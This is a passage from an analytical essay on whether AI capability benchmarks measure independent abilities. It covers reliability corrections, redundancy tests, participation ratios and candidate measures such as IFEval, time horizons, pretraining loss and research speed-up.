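For the noisy test above, the halves would correlate at about 0.33, which gives a reliability of 0.5. Dividing the observed 0.67 by √(0.5 × 0.9) gives the true correlation of 1, so the apparent independence was due to noise. If the halves had correlated at 0.82 instead, the reliability would be 0.9 and the corrected correlation 0.74, which would mean the test measures something partly different. Chance can skew the result of a single split, so *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) averages ten random splits.

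*The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) measures how much irrelevant text in a prompt changes a model's results on each question, and finds almost no correlation between models in which questions are affected. Each measurement compares 20 runs of a question with the extra text to 20 without it. To show that the low correlation is real, the paper randomly splits these runs, rather than the questions, into halves. On MMLU-Pro, this gives the measurements a reliability of at least 0.75 for all eight models. Noise could therefore have reduced a true correlation by at most a quarter, far too little to explain values near zero.

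Rerunning a benchmark on the same questions captures less of the error in its model rankings than splitting the questions does, because reruns miss the error that comes from which questions the test happens to contain. If a model's output has no randomness, a second run gives identical answers, so the measured reliability is perfect but meaningless. Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, therefore vary the wording of the instructions and the order of the answer options. They treat the number of worked examples in the prompt as a separate condition because it can reverse which model scores higher. On a set of school science questions, Qwen2-1.5B was 3.8 points behind Llama-3.2-3B with no examples and 16.6 points ahead with two.

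A correction for measurement error depends on which part of a test researchers repeat. *CompanionBench* (Liu, Chai and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 AI agents in conversations with simulated users who wanted emotional support. The agents' overall quality correlated at only 0.25 with how deeply users confided in them. When the AI judges scored the English conversations a second time, the two rankings by depth correlated at 0.81 and the two by quality at 0.95. Correcting for this scoring error raises 0.25 only to 0.28.

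The second scoring used the same conversations, so it doesn't show how much the results would change with new ones. The change would probably be small, because each agent had 500 conversations per language. A bigger limitation is that there were only 28 agents, so a correlation of 0.25 has a 95% interval of roughly −0.1 to 0.6.

The correction can fail when reliability is low. Li and Ni applied it to two measures of how difficult training images are, in each of 100 image classes. In 70 classes it gave impossible correlations, above 1 in absolute value, because some estimated reliabilities were close to zero or negative. They propose correcting only when both reliabilities are significantly above zero, and then dividing by the high end of each estimate.

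When correcting the correlation between two benchmarks for measurement error, using the high end of the reliability estimate helps avoid overstating the correlation. For a claim of independence, the risk is understating it, so the cautious choice is the low end. A benchmark whose reliability is too uncertain to make this correction should not count as independent.

High reliability doesn't prove that a test measures a new ability, because a grading rule can produce the same distortion every time. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) compares two cybersecurity benchmarks of how well models rate the severity of software vulnerabilities. Their rankings of the same ten models barely agree, with a Kendall's τ of 0.29 (1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation). But the benchmarks extract and grade answers by incompatible rules. Grading the same answers under both sets of rules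 would show how much of the disagreement comes from the grading.

Desai and colleagues screened their 56 benchmarks for such problems before comparing them and removed eight, four because of saturation and four after checking those benchmarks' rankings against results from HELM, an established evaluation project. That check can reveal tests that mainly reward answering in the expected format.

### Leaving one benchmark out

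Once a benchmark has passed a reliability check, the simplest test of overlap has three steps:

1. Compute the participation ratio of the whole battery.
2. Remove the benchmark and compute the ratio again.
3. Put it back and do the same for each of the others, to see which removal matters most.

Sha and Zhao removed the six benchmarks of the Open LLM Leaderboard one at a time and measured how much the participation ratio changed from its full-set value of 1.66. Removing MMLU-Pro changed it by less than 0.02. Removing IFEval changed it by 0.30, the most of any benchmark. Sha and Zhao call IFEval the only irreplaceable benchmark of the six.

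The figure of 0.30 is hard to interpret without a reliability estimate. Adding a column of random numbers with the same variance as an average benchmark would raise the ratio from 1.66 to 2.16, a larger change than IFEval makes.

Leave-one-out can also miss an ability that two benchmarks share. Suppose a battery has two coding tests that correlate at 0.95 and two vision tests that correlate at 0.95, and the two pairs are uncorrelated with each other. Removing one vision test lowers the participation ratio only from 2.1 to 1.9, but removing both lowers it to 1.05. So the tiny effect of removing MMLU-Pro is a reason to drop either MMLU-Pro or its near-duplicate BBH, but not both.

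The 0.7 rule can also miss a benchmark that several existing ones jointly predict, because it checks correlations one pair at a time. Suppose a new benchmark's score is the average of three unrelated existing scores. It correlates at only 0.58 with each of them, yet the three together predict it perfectly.

### The redundancy check of Maimon and colleagues

Maimon and colleagues avoid that gap by predicting each task from all the others. Their check compares a task with the rest of the battery in several ways:

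1. **Raw scores.** The task counts as redundant if it correlates above 0.90 with another task, or if a regression on the other tasks explains more than 80% of its variance.
2. **Known skills.** It counts as redundant if adding it changes the variance explained by the factors by less than 1%. It counts as novel if the factors reproduce its standardised scores with a mean squared error above 0.10, or if all its loadings are below 0.3.
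3. **Effect on the factors.** It counts as redundant if the factors turn by less than 15 degrees when the task enters the analysis.
4. **Total.** Each sign of novelty counts as +1 and each sign of redundancy as −1, and the average places the task between −1 and 1.

Maimon and colleagues found that HellaSwag and two tests of sentiment in film reviews, SST-2 and IMDb, were redundant. The novel tasks included BLiMP (grammar), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and GPQA, but none of these added a new factor. The paper concludes that novel tasks make the existing skills easier to measure.

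The paper's thresholds are illustrative and need adjusting for the size of the data. With 60 models, an ordinary regression on 43 other tasks would explain about 73% of the variance in a column of random numbers, and would explain more than 80% about one time in five. The 15-degree threshold doesn't separate the tasks, because removing any one task rotated the factors by at most 2.4 degrees.

Noise is a problem here too, because it can make a test of a familiar skill look novel. A test with a reliability of 0.5 can't have a reproduction error much below 0.5, which is five times the threshold for novelty.

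The paper's appendix adds a step that subtracts the part of the new task's scores that the known skills predict, then checks whether what remains correlates with the remainders of other tasks. A new skill that another task also measures should produce such a correlation, while random error should not. The suggested threshold of 0.2 is too low for 60 models, because about one in eight unrelated pairs of tasks would exceed it by chance.

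### Zhu's two tests

*One Capability or Many?* asks whether economic benchmarks, meaning tests of paid professional work or of long tasks with tools, measure something that a general index misses. Zhu applied two tests to four of them. The structural test asks whether the benchmarks form a factor of their own:

1. Apply date adjustment to every benchmark.
2. Fit factors that are allowed to correlate, and use parallel analysis to decide how many to keep.
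3. Check whether the economic benchmarks all load at least 0.40 on one of those factors, and less on any other.

The predictive test asks whether several factors predict a benchmark better than one index does:

1. Set one benchmark aside and divide the models into five groups.
2. Using four of the groups, compute factors from the other eleven benchmarks and fit a regression that predicts the missing one.
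3. Predict the scores of the fifth group, and repeat until every model has a prediction.
4. Do the same with the plain mean of the eleven benchmarks, and compare the mean squared errors.

Computing the factors afresh each time keeps the models being predicted from influencing the prediction.

The economic benchmarks failed the structural test because parallel analysis kept only one factor, so they could not form a separate one. The agentic factor in Zhu's three-factor analysis doesn't count because the rule fixed in advance did not support keeping three factors.

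They passed the predictive test. The mean index already explained 77% of their variance, and three factors raised this to 81%. The table gives the reduction in mean squared error as a fraction of a benchmark's total variance.

| Benchmark | Error reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 0.026 | 0.010 to 0.044 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 0.028 | 0.001 to 0.056 |
| τ³-Banking | 0.056 | 0.008 to 0.103 |
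| τ²-Bench | 0.038 | −0.011 to 0.086 |
| All four | 0.037 | 0.019 to 0.055 |

The overall gain was nearly the same (0.038) with one row per base model, and it stayed positive with two, four or five factors.

These figures come from ridge regression, a linear method that keeps coefficients small to avoid fitting noise. Another linear method gave 0.036. Two methods based on decision trees, which predict in steps, gave the opposite result. Using three factors increased the error by 0.23 with one and 0.18 with the other, and the error rose for all four benchmarks.

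The tree methods also predicted less accurately than ridge regression from the mean index alone, and 96 models is a small sample for such flexible methods. The reversal is therefore probably due more to the methods than to the benchmarks. But Zhu's plan had not specified a method, so the positive result is weaker evidence than if the plan had specified ridge regression.

### How both verdicts can be right

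The tests set very different standards. A second dimension counts as a factor only if it is larger than chance would produce among 96 models, whereas it passes the prediction test if it improves predictions consistently, even by a little.

In an invented battery of six agentic and six academic benchmarks, scores correlate at 0.82 within each group and 0.74 between groups. The first eigenvalue is 9.54 and the second is 0.66, far below the level of about 1.6 that parallel analysis requires for a second factor with 96 models. Parallel analysis would therefore miss the division between the two groups, even though it was built into the battery. The mean of the other eleven benchmarks explains 75.7% of the variance in any one benchmark, while separate averages for the two groups explain 79.0%. This gain of 3.3 percentage points is close to the one Zhu found.

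No benchmark in this battery is unique. The prediction improves because each benchmark shares its second dimension with five others, and the gain is the same for all twelve. Similarly, in Zhu's real data, three factors also improved predictions for seven of the eight non-economic benchmarks, and the average gain across those eight (0.048) was larger than for the economic ones.

The predictors of each economic benchmark also included the other three economic benchmarks. Zhu notes that removing all four at once would be a stricter test, but did not run it.

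The gain might not require a second dimension. A plain mean weights noisy and precise benchmarks equally, so a regression on several factors could predict better just by using better weights. Predicting from a single well-weighted factor could test this explanation. Zhu tried the first factor alone, but it explained only 11% of the variance, so it was a poor substitute for a well-weighted index.

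A benchmark that shares nothing with the others would fail both tests, because it couldn't form a shared factor by itself and neither a mean nor several factors could predict it. Zhu's protocol classifies a benchmark that fails both as just another measure of general progress, but requires a test of an ability new to the battery to be checked against an outside measure. Without this exception, the protocol would reject the benchmarks that add the most.

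### A condition for eligibility

A better measure of independence is a benchmark's reliability minus the share of its variance that the other benchmarks can predict. What remains is repeatable but not available elsewhere in the battery. These invented cases show how the measure treats different kinds of test:

| Candidate | Reliability | Share predicted by the others | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
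| Precise near-duplicate | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| Noisy near-duplicate | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.03 |
| Random numbers | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mostly new ability | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

An eligibility rule could admit a benchmark as an independent term if:

- its split-half reliability is at least 0.8;
- the difference is at least 0.25, with a 95% interval that excludes zero;
- both results hold with one row per base model and after date adjustment;
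- the result does not depend on one question format or grading rule.

The two thresholds are judgement calls. With a reliability of 0.9, a difference of 0.25 means the other benchmarks account for at most 72% of the real differences between models on the new test.

Zhu's economic benchmarks probably wouldn't add independent terms. The three factors predicted 81% of their variance, so even with perfect reliability, the average difference between reliability and predicted variance would be only 0.19. Adjusting for date could change this, since the prediction test used unadjusted scores. A formative index might still need these benchmarks to cover paid work, but they should share weight with the tests they overlap.

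Prediction is less accurate with few models, so any benchmark looks more independent. As a control, one can split an existing benchmark in half and test one half as if it were new. If that half qualifies under the rule while the other is still in the battery, there are too few models or the prediction method is too weak.

The calculations take very little compute, and Zhu has published free code that runs both of the study's tests on a table of scores. The main expense is running the models. A benchmark with 200 tasks needs 12,000 attempts to cover 60 models once, though the split-half check can reuse those attempts.

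A pilot could reject obvious duplicates with fewer attempts than the full test. Maimon and colleagues ran a new task on 12 varied models and used the results to predict the other models' scores. For well-represented kinds of task, the predicted and actual scores correlated above 0.85 on average. For a benchmark with 200 tasks, running 12 models takes 2,400 attempts, and checking the predictions means running a few more models. If the predictions are accurate, the benchmark is probably redundant. Otherwise, it needs the full test, because 12 models are too few to tell a new ability from noise.

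Artificial Analysis already runs every benchmark itself, so the extra work would mostly be keeping the result of each question. Epoch AI would find the rule harder to apply, because it takes the scores for most of its benchmarks from other organisations and would need their question-level results to estimate reliability.

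## Is a broader and more independent pool of measures available?

A broader pool is available, but using it would probably bring only a modest gain. Tests of instruction following and of restraint overlap less with an existing index than ordinary benchmarks do. Tests of long agentic work and human time horizons mostly repeat what the index already contains. Measures from outside benchmarking, such as the speed-up of AI research, cover few models or only one company.

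By the formula for equal correlations, twelve terms count as three only if their correlation is no higher than 0.52, and as four only if it is no higher than 0.43. Zhu's twelve benchmarks have an average correlation of 0.79. Adding terms raises the limit only slightly, since forty terms would still need a correlation no higher than 0.48 to count as four.

For many candidates, the only evidence is their correlation with general capability. If the terms share only a general factor, the targets of 0.52 and 0.43 correspond to correlations with general capability of 0.72 and 0.65.

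### Candidate benchmarks

IFEval, which tests whether models follow formatting instructions, has the best data, with scores for 4,576 open models. Programs can check the answers, so it is cheap to run. In Sha and Zhao's test, removing IFEval changed the Open LLM Leaderboard's participation ratio by 0.30. If the ratio fell from 1.66 to 1.36 and the six benchmarks have similar variances, IFEval's typical correlation with the other five is about 0.48. Twelve terms that all correlated with each other at 0.48 would count as 3.4 independent terms.

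Part of that independence may come from the mix of models. The leaderboard includes both pretrained models and models trained to chat, and chat training improves instruction following more than it improves answers to science questions. A buyer choosing between finished products would not see that difference. In the smaller group of 188 models, however, IFEval correlated negatively with MuSR (−0.31), GPQA (−0.27) and MMLU-Pro (−0.15).

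Saturation is a bigger problem for instruction following, since IFBench, a newer test of the same kind, lasted only ten months in the Artificial Analysis index.

Readiness to admit ignorance could be an independent measure because two models that know the same facts can differ greatly in how often they guess when they don't know the answer. AA-Omniscience was in the main block of Zhu's benchmarks, but Zhu used a single score for it, so the result may be weak evidence about abstention alone. An abstention score also needs to be paired with an accuracy score, because a model that declined every question would never make up an answer. A developer might change a model's willingness to guess with a little extra training, so a low correlation in one generation of models may not last into the next.

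There is better evidence that vision tests measure something different, but they cover few models. Epoch AI's second component separated two vision tests from agentic tasks, and Ho and colleagues' single-dimension equation predicted GeoBench scores poorly. But Sha and Zhao had results for 134 agents on SWE-bench Verified and only 12 on SWE-bench Multimodal, which includes images. With 12 results, an observed correlation of 0.5 has a 95% interval from about −0.1 to 0.8. Models that can't process images have no vision score, so adding vision to an index means either dropping those models or leaving gaps in the data.

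Tests of dialogue with tools and of long projects overlap heavily with the rest. In Zhu's data, the plain average of the other eleven benchmarks predicted 77% of the variance in four such tests, a correlation of 0.88. That is far above 0.72, the level at which twelve terms would count as three independent ones. These tests are also expensive, which helps explain why only 26 of 548 configurations had a score on APEX-Agents.

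Games may not be a separate kind of measure either, since the Factorio Learning Environment loaded on Epoch AI's second component along with tests of operating desktop software. A game whose rules no model has seen might load differently, because no developer could have trained for it, but this advantage would fade once the rules were public.

The answers to forecasting questions can't leak because nobody knows them yet, and there will always be new questions to ask. But a question about next June can't separate models until next June, and developers may have replaced all of them by then.

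Robotics tests on real machines are slow in another way. Testing 60 models on a 200-task benchmark would take 12,000 attempts. At five minutes each, one robot would need 1,000 hours, or about six weeks without a break. Only models that can process camera images and control a machine could take part. An unusual format doesn't guarantee that either kind of test is independent, and both would need the same reliability and prediction checks as any other candidate.

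### Varied logic matters more than varied topics

Sha and Zhao found that adding subjects, which is how designers usually try to broaden a battery, achieves little. MMLU-Pro covers 14 subjects, from biology to economics, and the average rank correlation between pairs of subjects is 0.95. For maths and physics it is 0.99.

The seven groups that Sha and Zhao found among the 20 categories of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, using results from 109 models, show where tasks do come apart:

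| Group | Categories |
|---|---|
| Choosing and combining several functions | 6 |
| Dialogue over several turns | 5 |
| Simple calls in Python, Java and JavaScript | 3 |
| Web search | 2 |
| Sensitivity to format | 1 |
| Irrelevance detection | 1 |
| Live irrelevance | 1 |

(These sizes add up to 19, so the paper's list leaves one category out.)

Changing the task made a difference, but changing the programming language made almost none. In the two irrelevance categories, none of the available functions suits the request, so the model should call none of them. One of these categories, live irrelevance, correlated negatively with most of the others. A likely reason is that a model that calls functions readily gains points in other categories but loses them in live irrelevance.

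That resembles abstention, which suggests that the most independent tests measure restraint rather than another difficult skill. But a model that never called a function would get a perfect score on the irrelevance tests, so a designer would have to score restraint together with ordinary calls. Restraint also accounts for little of the total variance in the leaderboard, where one component explains 81% of the variance across individual tasks.

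Sha and Zhao made a more controlled comparison using BigCodeBench, the set of practical programming tasks. They got a participation ratio of about 18 for 100 tasks that all use pandas, a library for handling tables of data, and about 19 for 100 tasks drawn from seven libraries. The 100 tasks with the most similar results gave about 10, but this is weak evidence because choosing tasks for their similar results necessarily lowers the ratio.

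Sha and Zhao then tried to predict which pairs of tasks would correlate. Sharing a library hardly mattered (a correlation of 0.06). Shared libraries, difference in difficulty and solution length together explained only 10.6% of the variation in the correlations between tasks. They attribute the other 89% to the tasks' logic, meaning their algorithms, the order in which steps depend on each other, and what it takes to understand the specification.

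They did not measure logic directly, though, and some of the 89% must be due to chance. With 153 models, even unrelated tasks typically have a correlation of about 0.08, positive or negative, and the average size of the correlations in BigCodeBench is only 0.13.

Other coding benchmarks support their explanation. On SWE-bench, where every task follows the same sequence (read a bug report, find the code, edit it, run the tests), the average correlation between tasks is about twice as large, at 0.27. On LiveCodeBench, it is 0.25.

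For an index, this suggests adding tests that require different kinds of response, such as declining, asking a question or revising a plan, before adding another academic subject. But the evidence comes from pass/fail results within coding and function-calling benchmarks. Averaging hundreds of logically varied tasks into one score still gives the index only one term, so designers would have to report each kind of task separately.

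### Human time horizons

The benchmarks already contain most of the information in the time horizon, even though the time horizon is based on the length of task a model can complete and looks like a different kind of measure.

Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line from their capability scale to the logarithm of the time horizon, using about 60% of the models, and checked it on the rest. The $R^2$ was 0.85, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.92. The comparison covered only about 26 models, which left roughly ten for checking, so the 95% interval for the correlation runs from about 0.7 to 0.98. Single benchmarks predicted the time horizon less well, with a median $R^2$ of 0.62 among the 18 that had enough data and 0.75 for GPQA Diamond.

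Both measures also accelerated in 2024. Epoch AI found that growth in the best ECI score sped up by 90% in April and growth in the time horizon by 40% in October.

Under the eligibility rule suggested earlier, a term's reliability must be at least 0.25 higher than the share of its variance that the other terms predict. If they predict 85% of the time horizon's variance, it would need a reliability of at least 1.10, which is above the maximum of 1. The time horizon therefore doesn't qualify as an independent term unless the true overlap is much lower than Ho and colleagues' estimate.

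The time horizon could still be one more indicator of general capability in a reflective index, but its scale needs care. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Raising a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, but an index that used the logarithm would count these two tenfold increases equally.

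Errors in the human times matter less for this purpose. ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that a systematic error in these times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the estimated doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that multiplies every model's horizon by the same factor only adds a constant to the logarithms, so it leaves their correlations with other terms unchanged.

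The larger problem is a shortage of long tasks. In January, METR (2026), the nonprofit that publishes the time horizon, noted that even its enlarged set had relatively few tasks that the latest models could not do. Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the set was nearly saturated by March. The estimated time horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. At one doubling every four months, that interval covers more than a year of progress, so the measure could barely separate the leading models.

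METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two that depend on judgment. In one, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. In the other, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

Tasks like these may be more independent than coding tasks, because developers can't easily train a model on work that no program can grade. But if every model fails a task completely, the scores don't vary, so they can't correlate with anything. The design task can become a term in the index only when some models start to succeed at it. Until then, people will have to write most of the new tests.

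### Pretraining loss

Pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text, differs much more from capability scores than the time horizon does. As Kaplan points out, loss doesn't reflect the effects of reinforcement learning, so models with the same loss can end up with very different abilities.

oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's post, lists the figures for four OpenAI models. The capability scores are from AECI, Anthropic's private version of the ECI. The last column gives the models' positions on the public scale of Ho and colleagues, using the high-effort settings of o1 and o3.

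| Model | Loss (lower is better) | AECI | Ho and colleagues' scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 | 1.77 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 | 2.28 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 | 2.51 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 | 2.09 |

GPT-4o and o1 have nearly equal losses, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower. The four models rank in the same order on the public scale as on AECI, so the mismatch with loss doesn't come from Anthropic's private benchmarks. On the public scale, the gap between GPT-4o and o1 equals about 11 months of frontier progress.

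Anthropic's models show the same thing. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have almost the same loss but AECI scores of 130, 133 and 140. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 to reinforcement learning.

Across the four OpenAI models, loss and AECI have almost no correlation (0.08). This figure shouldn't go into a correlation matrix, because Kaplan chose these models to show that the two measures can disagree. A fairer test would use all the models with a known loss, and the evidence from those is mixed. Mowshowitz points out that loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, a period in which capability scores rose a great deal. Loss then began to fall quickly. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures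 and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast.

A low correlation wouldn't be enough reason to add loss to the index. An index of what finished models can do already reflects both pretraining and later training. Adding loss would count pretraining twice and raise GPT-4.5 relative to o3, although o3 was the more capable product. Loss fits better in a set of measures meant to anticipate progress, since a strong pretrained model may improve a lot after reinforcement learning.

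OpenAI's and Anthropic's data also can't go in one column, because OpenAI's 13 values come from a fixed set of text from its own codebase and Anthropic measures its models on its own code. Only the slopes of their curves are comparable. OpenAI's set of text is small, and Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord worries the shape of the curve could be a measurement artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts it.

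### Productivity and the speed of research

A field trial of productivity compares how fast people work with and without an AI model. This is closer to what a buyer wants to know than any benchmark result. It also depends partly on things that benchmarks leave out, such as how long people spend checking the model's work, so it may well be less correlated with the index's other terms.

Every cell of the score matrix would need its own trial. Suppose the times people take for comparable tasks have a standard deviation of 0.5 on a natural-log scale. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% difference in speed between two models, a trial needs about 430 tasks per model. For 60 models, at two hours a task, that is about 52,000 hours, or 26 years of full-time work. Reusing the same people would reduce that total, but a trial that compares two or three models is much more realistic than one that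 covers all 60.

Surveys are cheaper but less reliable. In May, METR (2026) reviewed a risk report in which Anthropic relied partly on a survey of how its staff used a model. METR concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, the wording and coarseness of its questions, and people's difficulty in estimating such effects accurately.

Kwa (2026) used output instead. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa applied several standard economic models and concluded that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' effective output, assuming that each line of code was as good and as concise as before. That is a strong assumption, since AI agents could easily write longer code for the same job. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's conclusion.

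A deeper problem with including the speed of AI research in the index is that it describes a company, not a model. It depends on the company's computing power, staff and tools as well as on the AI it uses. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three measures: how much of the research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Only the first is close to measuring a capability. Anthropic published figures only for itself, so we can't tell whether the companies with the highest-scoring models also have the most automated research.

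Estimates of the speed-up may also reuse the index. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) notes that the public version of METR's case centres on AECI, which has recently risen about twice as fast as before. A speed-up calculated from an index can't serve as an independent term in that index. METR also had access to Anthropic's data on training, computing power and internal benchmarks, and to interviews with staff. That evidence might supply an independent term, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

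### Why candidates rarely become terms

Existing measures often can't be compared. Of the 38 benchmarks in the study by Ho and colleagues, 20 had fewer than five models in common with the time-horizon data, too few to tell how independent they are of it. The newest benchmarks are the least certain, because few models do well on them. For that reason, Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of these benchmarks.

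Running more models would fill the gaps for ordinary benchmarks, but it costs money. It would not help with private data, and it is often too late for old models that companies have withdrawn. Measures that need human effort add labor costs. If three experts each attempt 40 tasks that take 40 hours, collecting the human times alone requires 4,800 hours of work, or $480,000 at $100 an hour, and the benchmark may still saturate within a year.

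Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, conclude that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. This makes it important to write and run new tests quickly. If a test takes a year to write and six months to run on enough models, it may have stopped separating the best models by the time we can tell that it was independent.

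### How far the count could rise

The next table starts with twelve terms that all correlate with each other at 0.79 and replaces some of them. The new terms correlate with every other term at 0 in one column and at 0.48, the estimate for IFEval, in the other.

| Terms replaced | Participation ratio, unrelated terms | Participation ratio, terms like IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 2.1 | 1.8 |
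| 4 | 3.1 | 2.2 |
| 6 | 4.7 | 2.7 |
| 8 | 7.4 | 3.1 |
| 12 | 12 | 3.4 |

Four unrelated benchmarks would be enough for a count of three, but none of the candidates with good coverage is close to unrelated. With benchmarks like IFEval, an index would have to replace eight of its twelve benchmarks to reach three, and it could never reach four. Replacing two to four benchmarks, which seems feasible, would give a count of about two.

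One view is that a general factor will dominate any pool of benchmarks, however imaginatively it is chosen. On the full Open LLM Leaderboard, all 15 pairs of benchmarks correlate positively, even when one tests following format instructions and the other tests reasoning about short mystery stories. Several tests of paid work and tool use that were designed to measure something new also fell into the main block in Zhu's data. More computing power and better training methods improve performance on so many tasks that it would be odd for a test of capability to be unaffected by them.

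The best argument for the opposing view, that current pools are narrow, is that training and benchmarks favour the same tasks. Reinforcement learning is easiest where a program can check the answer, as in maths and coding, and benchmarks are cheapest to grade there too. Designers therefore tend to test the abilities that training has improved most. If so, part of the general factor reflects what is easy to check, and adding judgment tasks that need human graders might considerably lower the correlations between benchmarks.

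The models may also be too alike, since a pool of tasks can only reveal differences that exist among the models tested. When Sha and Zhao added one older agent to the group of recent agents on SWE-bench, the participation ratio rose in 86% of trials.

The first view fits the published correlations better, since even the least similar candidates rarely have correlations near zero across a full range of models. The second could still be right about judgment, restraint and vision, where too few models have comparable scores to tell. Settling the question would require running about a dozen tests, chosen for differences in task logic and grading, on the same 60 or more models. An average correlation near 0.5 between the tests would support an index with about three independent terms, while an average near 0.7 would mean that even an unusually varied pool has fewer than two independent terms.

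Any resulting set of measures would need regular updating, because developers train for what people measure. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks fell in the range of lengths that mattered most for the time horizon, that these were mostly cybersecurity contests and machine-learning work, and that OpenAI had openly targeted those skills. If a new measure were added to a well-known index, developers could target it too, and its scores could soon rise along with the rest. Index makers already replace benchmarks that saturate. To keep three independent measures, they would also have to replace any that had become predictable from the others.
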